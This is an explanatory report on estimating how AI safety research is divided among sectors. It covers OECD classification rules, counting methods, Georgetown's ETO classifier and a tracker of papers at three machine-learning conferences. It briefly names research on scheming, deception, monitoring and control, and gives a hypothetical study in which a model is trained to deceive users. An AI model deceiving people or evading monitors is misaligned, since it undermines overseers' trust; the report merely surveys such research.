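# How AI safety research is divided among companies, universities, nonprofits and governments: the estimates and how they are made

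## What has to be decided before safety research can be counted

AI safety research is work on preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. It includes experiments on how a language model arrives at its answers and tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user break into a computer network. The companies that build the most advanced systems do part of this work, and university departments, independent nonprofits and government institutes do the rest. Several groups have tried to measure the shares, some by counting papers, others by counting staff or adding up grants. Their figures are hard to compare because each group had to decide for itself what qualifies as safety research, which unit to count it in, and which organisation to credit when several worked on the same project.

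The people who want these estimates are mostly deciding how to allocate money or time. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) argue in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that funders who ignore what companies are likely to study anyway may pay for the same work twice, and might do better to fund something different. This applies to foundations and governments alike. Researchers choosing an agenda (a line of safety research with its own problem and methods) have a similar interest. Delaney and colleagues suggest, for example, that academics are well placed to work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people can follow, because it does not require the largest models and lends itself to publication. Governments also have an interest in oversight. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared companies with universities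 in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, partly to argue that outside researchers need access to data on AI products already in use.

### The four sectors

Safety research is usually divided among companies, universities, nonprofits and governments. National statistical offices have long sorted all research and development in much this way, under guidelines that date from a 1963 meeting in Frascati, Italy. The seventh edition of those guidelines is the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries.

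The OECD's *Institutional sectors and classifications for R&D statistics* (2015), a chapter of the manual, uses a decision tree to sort organisations. An organisation that sells its output at economically significant prices is a company. Any other organisation belongs to government if government controls it, and otherwise to the private nonprofit sector. Regardless of these rules, institutions that provide formal higher education go into a separate sector, whatever their legal form and whoever finances them, along with the research centres whose research they control or administer.

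Under the OECD's rules, an AI developer that sells access to its models is a company even if a nonprofit foundation controls it. A safety centre inside a university belongs to the university sector even if it is funded entirely by philanthropy. A nonprofit that AI companies set up to serve their common interests is counted with the companies, as are trade associations and industry-controlled institutes. An institute is under government control if officials can appoint its managers or otherwise direct its programme. Where that is unclear, the main source of funding may decide, so a nonprofit that depends on government contracts could be counted as part of government. Self-employed researchers who sell their work to others are counted with companies, while independent researchers who pursue their own questions in their own time are left out of the statistics.

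### Who pays, who employs and who does the work

A project's funder, the researcher's employer and the performer (the organisation where the work takes place) can belong to three different sectors, so classifying organisations by sector is not enough to classify the research.

The OECD strongly recommends collecting data from the organizations that perform research, and says statisticians should ask each performer where its money came from. The performer knows whether the money was spent on research, how much of it was, and in which year, while a funder often cannot tell how much of a grant the recipient passed on to someone else. A country's total is the sum of what its performers spent on in-house research. Statisticians lay this out as a grid of performing sectors against funding sectors, which shows, for example, how much university research was paid for by business. Reports from funders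 remain useful for learning what funders intend. When the performers' total and the funders' total disagree, the OECD asks countries to publish the difference and, where they can, explain it.

The OECD's rule also guards against counting money twice. Suppose a foundation gives $1 million to a nonprofit, which spends $200,000 on its own researchers and passes $800,000 to a university laboratory. Adding up what each organization received gives $1.8 million of research. Under the rule, the foundation funded $1 million of research, of which the nonprofit performed $200,000 and the university $800,000. Someone who has only the funders' announcements can easily count such grants twice.

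Counts of AI safety research mostly rely on public lists of grants, staff pages and the author lines of papers. A list of grants shows the funder and the first recipient. An author line shows the affiliation each author chose to print, usually their employer. Neither reliably shows which organization did the research, so a "nonprofit share" calculated from grants measures something different from one calculated from papers.

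### Papers, people and money

Papers are the easiest of the three units to count because they are public and dated and list their authors' affiliations. But a count of papers misses unpublished work, and there are reasons to think it misses the most at companies. Delaney and colleagues list several: a technique that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, so publishing it helps competitors; the details of a safeguard can help people trying to defeat it; governments may see a national security problem; and writing a paper takes effort. The gap also varies by research agenda. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability results are fairly harmless to publish, whereas some research on attacking and defending models is safer kept private. A low count of papers on defences could therefore mean either that little work is being done or that the work is being kept private.

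A count can miss even published work, depending on which sources it uses. When Strauss and colleagues used OpenAlex, an open database of research papers, it contained no papers from Anthropic, so they had to collect that company's research from its website. Papers also vary in how much work they represent, since a single paper can come from three months of one student's time or two years of a large team's.

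Counting people gets round secrecy to some extent, since a company that publishes little may still list its staff. But a headcount treats everyone on the list alike. The remedy in official statistics is the full-time equivalent, or FTE, which the OECD defines as a ratio:

FTE = hours actually spent on research in the year ÷ hours conventionally worked in a full-time year

A professor who spends two days of a five-day week on safety research counts as 0.4 of a full-time equivalent (FTE). Ten such professors are a headcount of ten but only four FTEs, and a count limited to people whose main job is safety research would include none of them. The choice of measure affects universities most, because people there divide their time between teaching and several lines of research. Nobody can count as more than one FTE in a year, so a researcher with posts at a university and a company can't inflate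 the FTE total, but may appear in two headcounts. The OECD advises statisticians to check contributions below 0.1 FTE, about twenty working days a year, and exclude trivial ones. The balance between sectors can also depend on whether the count includes doctoral students and the engineers and managers who support researchers. The OECD includes doctoral students who receive pay or a grant for their research. It counts the supporting engineers and managers as research personnel but not as researchers.

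Money is the most solid unit for counting grants, because a grant moves from one organisation to another and many funders announce what they give. But a total of grants leaves out what a company spends on its own safety team's salaries and computing power. The OECD's method would include both, because it asks the organisation doing the research for its wage and equipment costs as well as its outside funding. The computing costs would still be hard to divide, since the same computers may train a commercial model one week and run safety experiments the next. For equipment with mixed uses, the OECD suggests splitting the cost by the share of staff who use it for research, or by time or floor space. Only the company could do this for safety research, and it would first have to decide which of its researchers were doing safety. The OECD also leaves donated laboratory equipment and materials out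 of its spending totals because no money changes hands. By the same logic, free computing time that a company gives to a university would not be counted.

### The narrow and the broad definition

People who count safety research disagree most about which work to include. The narrow definition covers work on preventing large-scale harm from advanced AI, such as harm from misalignment (a system pursuing aims its developers did not intend), loss of human control, or catastrophic misuse. The broad definition adds work on the robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and reliability of any AI system.

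Delaney and colleagues define safety research narrowly, as technical research that helps to develop systems "unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks". They exclude some related work with the same goal, such as methods that make it harder to steal a dangerous model. Strauss and colleagues define it more broadly, as technical and policy research on reducing harm or improving reliability over a product's whole life, including after release. A paper on wrong medical answers from a chatbot could easily fit the second definition but not the first.

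Fairness is the simplest of the disputed topics. A study of whether a hiring program scores equally qualified men and women differently counts as safety research under the broad definition but not under the narrow one, because the harm, however serious, does not come from the system being advanced or out of control.

Adversarial robustness, a system's ability to behave properly when given inputs designed to make it fail, is harder to place. Much of the classic work concerns image classifiers, and a paper on stickers that make a car's camera misread a road sign fits only the broad definition. Research on prompts that trick a language model into explaining how to make a weapon fits the narrow definition well. Delaney and colleagues include robustness as one of their categories. Including the whole topic adds a lot of computer vision research to the count, but excluding it omits work on defences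 against catastrophic misuse.

Training on human feedback has people rate a model's answers, then uses further training to make the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and therefore easier to sell. Delaney and colleagues concede that there is no clear boundary between safety research and capabilities research. This topic probably affects the split between sectors more than any other. Companies have a commercial reason to study it, so counting all of it as safety research will tend to raise their share, and counting only the work on supervising systems that humans struggle to evaluate will tend to lower it.

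In a small collection, people can apply the definition by reading each abstract. For collections of thousands of papers, counters use a classifier, a program (often a language model) that sorts papers into categories from their titles and abstracts. It will sort borderline papers consistently only if its instructions specify where safety research ends.

### One paper under three rules

Suppose a paper meets the chosen definition of safety research and has four authors. Two, including the first author, are researchers at a university. The third works for an AI company. The fourth holds a fellowship from a nonprofit and lists it as an affiliation. A philanthropic foundation's grant covers the two university salaries and the fellowship, while the company pays its own employee.

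Under full counting, every organisation with an author on a paper gets credit for one whole paper, so a paper with a first author from a university and other authors from a company and a nonprofit is counted three times. Fractional counting divides one credit among the organisations according to their share of the authors. Strauss and colleagues use this rule, so if two of a paper's four authors come from OpenAI, the company receives half a paper and half of the citations. Lead attribution gives the whole paper to the organisation that the counter judges to have led it, usually the first author's, which in the first example is the university.

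Under each rule, credit can also go to whoever paid for the research. The OECD's scheme counts philanthropic money as coming from the nonprofit sector, so a foundation's credit goes to that sector.

| Credit goes to | Rule | Universities | Companies | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation the author names | Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The organisation the author names | Fractional counting | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
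| The organisation the author names | Lead attribution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The funder | Full counting | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The funder | Fractional counting | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| The funder | Lead attribution (main funder) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Universities get credit for the whole paper or none of it, depending on the row. Full counting is a fair measure of how many papers a sector takes part in, but it favours organisations that collaborate widely, and its totals exceed the number of papers. Fractional counting produces correct totals but gives equal credit to a first author who did most of the work and a fourth who gave occasional advice. Lead attribution avoids that problem but gives junior partners no credit, and its results depend heavily on how the counter identifies the leader. Delaney and colleagues credit a paper to a company if its first author lists the company as an affiliation or if the company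 publishes the paper on its own website, so their collection could count this paper as a company paper solely because a company published it on its website.

Suppose the nonprofit pays the fellow's stipend, but the fellow works every day in the university's laboratory as part of its project. The OECD would include the fellow among the university's external research personnel, because it counts grant holders where they do the research, whoever pays them. Fractional credit by performer is then 0.75 for universities, 0.25 for companies and nothing for nonprofits. Credit by funder gives nonprofits the 0.75 and universities nothing, with companies unchanged. If the fellow lists both affiliations on the paper, a counter who allows one per author has to choose. Strauss and colleagues give priority to institutions on their own list of companies and universities, so they would count a fellow who named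 both a nonprofit and a listed university under the university.

Government has no column in the table because none of the paper's authors work for it and it made no grant. If one of the university researchers were a professor paid from a public university's general budget, the OECD's convention would count that salary as government funding, and a quarter of the fractional credit by funder would move from nonprofits to government.

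## Georgetown's worldwide count of AI safety articles

The largest count of safety papers comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *Research Almanac* is a public dashboard on English-language research in AI and related technologies. Its AI safety page gives output, growth and citations by country, and lists the most active organisations and companies. It has no breakdown by sector, but readers can make a rough one from its tables.

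### How ETO finds the articles

ETO starts from its Merged Academic Corpus, a database of over 280 million scholarly articles from five sources, including OpenAlex. ETO's *Documentation* describes two classifiers that narrow this down. The first picks out articles about AI. ETO trained it on preprints that already had subject tags, then ran it on every article since 2010 with an English title or abstract. The second picks out safety research from those AI articles.

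To build the safety classifier, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as safety research or not. That is a small number of examples, so they also wrote 83 simple rules that each suggest a label. Most of the rules look for particular words, phrases or publication dates, and the remaining 14 check whether an article's wording places it in a group of similar articles. ETO applied the rules to the labelled articles and 15,000 unlabelled ones, and trained a statistical model on the results.

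When ETO tested the model against the staff labels, 73% of the articles the model flagged were safety research, and it found 80% of the safety research in the sample. If those rates held for all AI articles, there would be about 92 safety articles for every 100 flagged. They probably don't, because ETO drew some of its sample from conferences and workshops relevant to safety. Safety research is rare among AI articles as a whole, so even a low rate of false alarms could inflate the count considerably. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the roughly 1.8 million other AI articles from 2019–2024, that alone would add 18,000 to the count.

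The staff labels were uncertain too, as two people who independently labelled 256 of the articles agreed on 75% of them. The classifier seems to date from the Almanac's launch in May 2023, and ETO's list of changes mentions no new version since, so it may miss papers that use newer vocabulary.

ETO defined safety research for its labels as work on "ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. This is close to the broad definition. It covers robustness, explainability, bias, alignment with human intentions, monitoring, testing, and how people and AI systems work together. Papers on whether a car's camera still recognises pedestrians in fog would count, which is probably why the German car-parts maker Robert Bosch ranks eighth among companies.

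ETO leaves out most research on privacy and most research on public policy, even when the policy concerns AI safety. It also leaves out research agendas and is less likely to include papers whose main contribution is to reframe a problem. These rules exclude some conceptual writing on misalignment, so the count, though designed to be broad, misses a few papers that fit the narrow definition.

The restriction to English matters most for China. ETO has lost access to many Chinese journals it used to cover, and the Almanac doesn't include articles without an English title or abstract.

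### The share of AI research

In 2024, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles in 2017–2022, or 2% of all AI research. Safety research grew by 315% over the period. By comparison, ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that AI research as a whole grew by 121% to a total of about 1.2 million articles. The news site Semafor, which had early access to the findings, reported that safety made up 5% of American AI papers in 2017–2021 and 1% of Chinese ones. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles in 2018–2023 and again put the share at about 2%.

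The Almanac now covers 2019–2024. Its safety page lists 11,829 articles for the United States, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The same calculation from its AI research page gives about 1.85 million AI articles, so safety's share is now about 3%. The last column of the table below shows each country's safety articles as a share of its AI articles.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Safety as share of the country's AI articles |
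|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 1.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 3.2% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 1.2% |

China publishes far more AI research than the United States but fewer safety articles. The gap in safety articles is closing because Chinese safety output grew more than five times as fast as American output. India's growth rate is high mostly because it started with very few safety articles.

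Much of the apparent fall in the American share, from 40% in the 2024 edition to 30% in 2025 and 21% now, can't be real. Thirty per cent of 45,000 is 13,500 American articles for 2018–2023, yet the figure for 2019–2024 is 11,829. The newer period drops 2018 and adds 2024, and American output was rising, so the number should have gone up. The most likely cause is a change in the records. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a revision of the data on authors' affiliations, which may have removed some articles from the American total. Comparing shares from different editions of the Almanac is therefore not a reliable way to identify trends.

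### The split between companies and universities

The Almanac lists the ten companies with the most safety articles. The third column below compares each company's number of safety articles with its number of AI articles, which the Almanac gives for every company in the table except Bosch.

| Company | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Safety as share of the company's AI articles | Citations per safety article |
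|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 363 | 7.9% | 199.5 |
| Microsoft | 326 | 7.0% | 99.7 |
| IBM | 241 | 9.0% | 45.0 |
| Amazon | 194 | 7.9% | 59.0 |
| Tencent | 162 | 4.8% | 73.6 |
| Alibaba | 125 | 3.4% | 77.9 |
| Meta | 124 | 7.1% | 70.5 |
| Robert Bosch | 93 | not listed | 59.6 |
| Nvidia | 83 | 5.1% | 61.2 |
| Baidu | 76 | 4.2% | 63.1 |

Together they have 1,787 articles, or about 3% of the 56,000. This is only a rough estimate of the companies' share, for several reasons.

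ETO uses full counting, which pushes the figure up: an article by Google and Microsoft together counts twice in the sum of 1,787.

Other features of the data lower the figure. The list stops at ten companies and includes neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. ETO does not merge subsidiaries with their parents, and the Almanac's page about autonomous systems lists DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, separately from Google. Google's safety total probably leaves out DeepMind's papers too. Many articles also have no recorded affiliation. They count towards the 56,000 but can't count towards any company, so the total is too large for this purpose. The ten leading countries add up to only 57% of it, even though an article with authors in two countries counts for both.

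The companies' share still could not be very large. If a third of the articles lack affiliations, the ten companies have 4.8% of the remaining 37,500. For all companies to reach 25%, the others would need about 7,600 articles. None of them can have more than Baidu's 76, or it would be on the list, so this would take a hundred more companies, each publishing as much as Baidu. A 10% share is more plausible, since it would take 26 such companies or a larger number that published less.

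Seven of the top ten organisations are universities, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646 articles and Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588. The other three are Google, Microsoft and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body with 494. The seven universities have 3,241 articles between them, nearly twice as many as the ten companies.

The Almanac gives no total for universities, nonprofits or governments. A full split is possible because ETO's underlying database labels organisations as educational, commercial, nonprofit or governmental. That database isn't public, but a separate, free ETO dataset marks every AI safety article in OpenAlex, according to its *Documentation*. Anyone could combine those markers with OpenAlex's affiliation data to work out each sector's share.

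Companies seem to be more prominent in safety research than in AI research generally. The ten companies with the most AI articles have about 28,400 of the 1.85 million, or 1.5%, which is half the leading companies' share of safety articles. Every company in the table with a known figure also devotes more of its published AI research to safety than the worldwide 3%. Full counting and missing affiliations affect both sides of these comparisons, so the comparisons are more reliable than the estimate of the companies' share of safety articles. They don't show that companies are especially concerned about catastrophic risk, because companies would want to do much of the work ETO counts, such as making a product reliable or its decisions explainable, for commercial reasons.

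### Citations

Company papers are cited more than their number would suggest. The ten companies' safety articles average 97 citations each, compared with 48 for all American safety articles and 36 for Chinese ones. Google and Microsoft wrote or co-wrote about 1.2% of safety articles but 3.7% of the most cited tenth. A third of Google's articles are in that tenth, compared with a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's.

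Most of the companies' lead over the best universities is due to Google. The other nine companies average 71 citations per article, compared with 68 for the seven universities in the top ten. Google's AI articles as a whole average 168.5 citations, so its lead isn't specific to safety. These averages also depend heavily on a few popular papers, and under full counting a popular paper by Google and Stanford raises both averages. The citation figures are good evidence that Google's safety papers are widely read, but they only weakly support the claim that companies in general do more influential safety research than leading universities.

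### How the definition changes the total

In *Who Cares About Trust?*, Toney and Probasco (2023), from the same Georgetown centre as ETO, used a different method to measure the neighbouring field of "trustworthy AI". They searched AI papers from 2010–2021 for 13 terms from a risk-management guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, including reliability, privacy, fairness and safety. They found 322,209 papers, or 14% of the total, but many had little to do with trustworthy AI. Earlier work by the centre had found that papers using the word "safety" were often about using AI to solve other safety problems, such as checking whether cyclists wear helmets.

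To remove such papers, Toney and Probasco looked at clusters of papers linked by citations. They kept the 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers used one of the terms. Six dealt with attacks that make AI systems fail. Others covered algorithmic fairness, explainable AI and federated learning, a way of training a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place.

ETO's *Who cares about trust?* counts 29,858 articles in the 18 clusters over five years and compares this with the roughly 30,000 safety articles in the Almanac at the time. The totals are close partly by coincidence, because several of the clusters are about privacy, which ETO's definition of safety mostly leaves out, and some relevant work falls outside the 18. It is more telling to compare the 14% that Toney and Probasco got from a simple term search with the 2% that ETO got from its classifier.

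A stricter search finds far fewer articles. For *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of documents in Scopus, a large database of academic literature, for the phrases "AI safety" and "safe AI". They kept 608 documents from 1995 to June 2025, of which 445 date from 2019–2024. ETO counts about 56,000 for the same six years, more than 120 times as many. The phrase search misses much of the work on image classifiers and on explaining credit scores, because few researchers in those areas call their work "AI safety". It also misses papers that fit the narrow definition but use other terms, such as "alignment".

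It also changes the ranking of countries and institutions. The United Kingdom rises from 4% of ETO's articles to 19% of the Scopus documents, while China falls from 12% to 8%. The University of Louisville, in Kentucky, ties with Oxford for first place with 25 documents, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist there, is an author of 25 documents in the collection. In a count this small, one prolific researcher can put a university at the top. Companies still have a small share. Google and DeepMind have seven documents each, together about 2% of the total, and no other company is among the 20 leading institutions that Azmi and colleagues list.

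Including ethics papers can change the safety share a lot, even within a single study. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted papers accepted at machine-learning and ethics venues into AI safety and AI ethics, and found 1,282 safety papers in 2025 (6.4% of the total) and 1,213 ethics papers. Combining the two categories would nearly double the safety share if few papers belong to both. ETO's definition covers parts of both, including bias and the practical side of fairness. The share also depends on which AI papers are counted in the total. Safety research makes up about 3% of the worldwide AI literature, but it reached 8.3% at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2026, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*.

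## Every paper at three machine-learning conferences, 2019–2026

ETO's count covers articles of every quality. The AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset and website, covers only papers from the three leading machine-learning conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Machine-learning researchers usually publish their best work at conferences instead of in journals, and these three reject most submissions. In 2025, NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 valid submissions to its main track, or 24.5%, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

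*How much of ML research is about AI safety* presents the Tracker's method and main results. The Tracker's creators, who had a small grant from the nonprofit BlueDot, collected the 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. They looked for the organisations and funders behind each safety paper, and ranked the organisations under two counting rules.

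### How the Tracker sorts papers

DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sorted every paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. The first is AI safety, which here covers only misalignment and the risks of the most advanced systems. The others are truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities, which covers everything else.

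The safety class is close to the narrow definition because explainability and fairness, which ETO includes, go into other classes. ICLR's own subject areas don't separate safety from fairness. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that 535 submissions to ICLR 2024 had "Societal Considerations including Fairness, Safety, Privacy" as their primary area.

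A language model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains, such as interpretability, and rated on a seven-point scale how centrally the paper addresses safety.

A program searched the front matter and acknowledgments of the safety papers for names on the creators' list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention. It also chose a primary organisation for each paper, the one presumed to have led the work.

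The code, the instructions to the model and the model's reasoning for each safety paper are public, so readers can check why the model chose a label.

### Safety's share of accepted papers

The model labelled 2,328 papers as safety research, or 4.2% of the total.

| Year | Papers labelled as safety | Share of all accepted papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
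| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold between 2019 and 2026. The conferences grew more than fourfold, so safety's share of accepted papers grew about 25-fold. That figure depends heavily on the 2019 count, which was only nine papers. If the model had missed another nine that year, the share would have grown only about 12-fold. The increase from 2022, nearly ninefold in four years, is a more reliable estimate.

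The share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and papers often take a year or more to go from an idea to a conference. Much of the increase therefore probably came from research on training chatbots to follow instructions, getting past their safeguards, and studying how they work internally.

The table understates the most recent growth because it compares three conferences in 2025 with two in 2026. *Whose Safety?* lists the accepted papers at each venue, which add up to 7,033 for ICLR and ICML in 2025. If 6.1% of those were safety papers, the two conferences had about 430 in 2025, less than half the 999 they had in 2026.

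The same list provides a check on the Tracker's totals. The two sources have the same number of accepted papers for 2020, 2022 and 2023, and differ by one paper in 2024 and 70 in 2025. The only large gap is in 2021, when the Tracker has 298 more papers, but the safety share is 0.7% with either total. *Whose Safety?* gives a safety share of 6.4% for 2025, close to the Tracker's 6.1%, though its figure covers ten venues, including conferences on language processing and ethics.

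Both datasets contain only accepted papers, so they can't show whether researchers submitted more safety work or reviewers became more willing to accept it. Overall acceptance rates at the three conferences stayed between 20% and 30%, according to the Tracker's creators, but the rate for safety papers could still have changed.

### What the papers study

The 17 subdomains add up to exactly 2,328 because every paper gets only one. The second column gives the usual meaning of each term.

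| Subdomain | Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How a model's internal workings produce its answers | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as people intend | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | Resistance to inputs designed to cause failures | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | Filters, refusals and other protections against misuse | 199 | 8.5% |
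| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems whose work people struggle to evaluate | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Testing whether a model could help cause serious harm | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | Watching a model in use for signs of bad behaviour | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems interacting with one another | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people or hide their aims | 34 | 1.5% |
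| Agent foundations | Mathematical theory of goal-directed systems | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | Limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | Predicting AI progress and planning for it | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms | Models that researchers give a bad trait in order to study it | 5 | 0.2% |
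| Biorisk | AI's possible contribution to biological weapons | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems can have interests that matter morally | 2 | 0.1% |

The six largest subdomains account for 89% of the papers. Adversarial robustness was the largest from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023. Dangerous capability evaluations, monitoring, and scheming and deception grew from almost nothing.

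Giving each paper a single label undercounts subjects that overlap with others. Suppose researchers train a model to deceive its users and then test whether a monitoring program detects the deception. Their paper could reasonably be labeled model organisms, scheming and deception, or monitoring, but it will count toward only one of them.

Two of the three largest subdomains, alignment training and adversarial robustness, are disputed borderline cases under the narrow definition. Excluding adversarial robustness lowers safety's share of all accepted papers over the whole period from 4.2% to 3.6%, and excluding alignment training as well lowers it to 2.8%.

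The earlier *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* tried to settle such cases by the reason the research was done. (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to reshape society.) One of its compilers considered papers by Dan Hendrycks, a researcher known for his work on robustness, very borderline because they would probably have been written even if nobody worried about transformative AI. That test would exclude a good deal of the Tracker's adversarial robustness work, but it is hard to apply to thousands of papers because an abstract rarely shows whether the work would have been done anyway.

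### How the counting rule changes the ranking

MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors, has the most safety papers by lead attribution. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, comes second and Google DeepMind third. Companies do much better when a paper is credited to every organisation with an affiliated author.

| Organisation | Papers by lead attribution | Papers with any affiliated author |
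|---|---|---|
| MATS | 48 | not given |
| Mila | 46 | not given |
| Google DeepMind | 42 | 107 |
| OpenAI | 42 at most | 74 |
| Anthropic | 42 at most | 51 |

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* does not say how many papers OpenAI and Anthropic led, but neither is among the top three by papers led, so neither can have led more than DeepMind's 42. DeepMind led about two-fifths of the papers its researchers worked on. The paper attributes the difference to company researchers often co-authoring or mentoring projects that people elsewhere lead.

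The classifier holds companies to a stricter standard for lead credit than other organisations. It credits a company only if the company's own researchers led the paper, so DeepMind gets no credit for a paper with a single DeepMind author among university colleagues. The standard is looser for fellowship programmes, and MATS can get credit for a paper that only mentions it in the acknowledgments. According to a footnote, the classifier is deliberately lax about organisations other than companies. As a result, Mila received credit for some papers that its members only co-wrote or mentored, while Anthropic and DeepMind did not receive credit for similar contributions.

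The lead ranking therefore applies a stricter standard to companies than to everyone else. Applying the company standard to everyone would have put DeepMind first if MATS had lost at least seven papers and Mila at least five. That seems quite possible, though the published totals are not enough to tell. Applying the looser standard to everyone would have raised DeepMind's total from 42 towards 107, well ahead of both.

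The Tracker has no breakdown by sector, but its figures put some limits on the companies' share. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appear on 232, or about 10%, of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text was retrieved, counting joint papers once for each company. By lead attribution they have at most 126, or 5.5%. Other companies would add to both figures. The 10% is well above the 3% that ETO's ten leading companies have worldwide, also under full counting, so AI companies are considerably more visible at the most selective conferences than in the literature as a whole.

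The nonprofit and university shares are harder to estimate. MATS is a nonprofit, but its fellows often work or study at universities. Mila is also legally a nonprofit, but many of its researchers are professors and students at Montreal's universities. Crediting the 46 Mila papers to the authors' employers instead would move most of them to universities.

### Papers from outside the safety organisations

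About 600 of the 2,300 papers have a confirmed link to an organisation or funder on the creators' list. In 2019 five of the nine safety papers had one, or 56%. In 2026 only 150 of 954 did, or 16%. (The year's total was 999, but the creators could not retrieve the other 45 because their titles had changed significantly.)

Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point. Subtracting 2026 from the overall figures gives a better comparison. About 450 of 1,330 papers, or a third, had a link in 2019–2025. On this comparison the share halved in 2026, although the Tracker describes it as "slightly shrinking". The listed organisations still produced more papers each year, but the number of papers without a link grew much faster. There were about 800 in 2026 alone, nearly as many as in the previous seven years together.

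Some of the fall may come from the list. A list of established safety organisations will miss new ones and university groups that have recently taken up the subject. It may also miss much of the growth in China. According to 鉅亨網's *AI研究格局巨變*, a Taiwanese news report on an analysis of 5,356 papers at ICLR 2026, 43.7% had an author from an institution in mainland China, compared with 31.9% for the United States. The Tracker's creators name no Chinese organisations in their results, although Tsinghua University is among the ten organisations with the most articles in ETO's count. If the full list is similar, a safety paper from Tsinghua would usually count as having no link.

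The creators see the trend as a reason to improve the quality and relevance of interested researchers' existing work rather than increase the number of papers and researchers. Their argument would be more convincing with evidence that papers from outside the listed organisations are less relevant to safety. Comparing the centrality scores of papers with and without a link to those organisations could provide some evidence, but the creators' summary of their results doesn't include the scores.

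Authors thank Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, in 120 papers, about 5% of all the safety papers and a fifth of those with a confirmed link. The next most-thanked philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8.

Acknowledgments probably understate what foundations pay for. When a foundation funds a fellowship programme, a fellow may thank the programme and not the foundation. Many university researchers depend on public research grants, but no government funder appears in the results. A paper without a link may well have had a grant from another source.

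### How accurate the labels are

The creators adjusted their instructions to the model until they were satisfied with its decisions, but they don't report testing it against papers that people had labelled. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), a study of how well authors document their methods, used a language model to process 56,800 papers from five conferences and did check the results against datasets that people had annotated by hand. ETO also published its classifier's error rates. Without such a test, nobody can tell how many of the 2,328 papers were included by mistake or how many safety papers the model missed.

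In 2019–2022 the model labelled 114 of 16,042 papers as safety research, or 0.7%. Even if all 114 labels were wrong, the same error rate would produce only about 85 wrong labels in 2026, when the model flagged 999 papers. A constant rate of false alarms is therefore very unlikely to explain the growth. But the rate may have risen, because many more papers now deal with chatbots that invent facts or give unreliable answers, and these papers fall close to the safety class's boundary, which the creators call "inherently fuzzy".

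They also warn that some papers in the safety class are only loosely connected to realistic risks. They considered scoring papers for relevance to existential risk but decided against it because they found that language models judge this poorly and people sometimes disagree. The centrality score measures something slightly different but depends on the same kind of judgement. The creator of a similar database, described in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, had Claude score papers for novelty and applicability, and advised readers not to rely too heavily on the results.

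The creator of *The Guardrail*, a website that collects safety research, has used a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, to tag papers from NeurIPS and ICLR 2025. Comparing those tags with the first set of labels, paper by paper, would show where the labels differ, but it wouldn't reveal errors that both models make.

### What the Tracker leaves out

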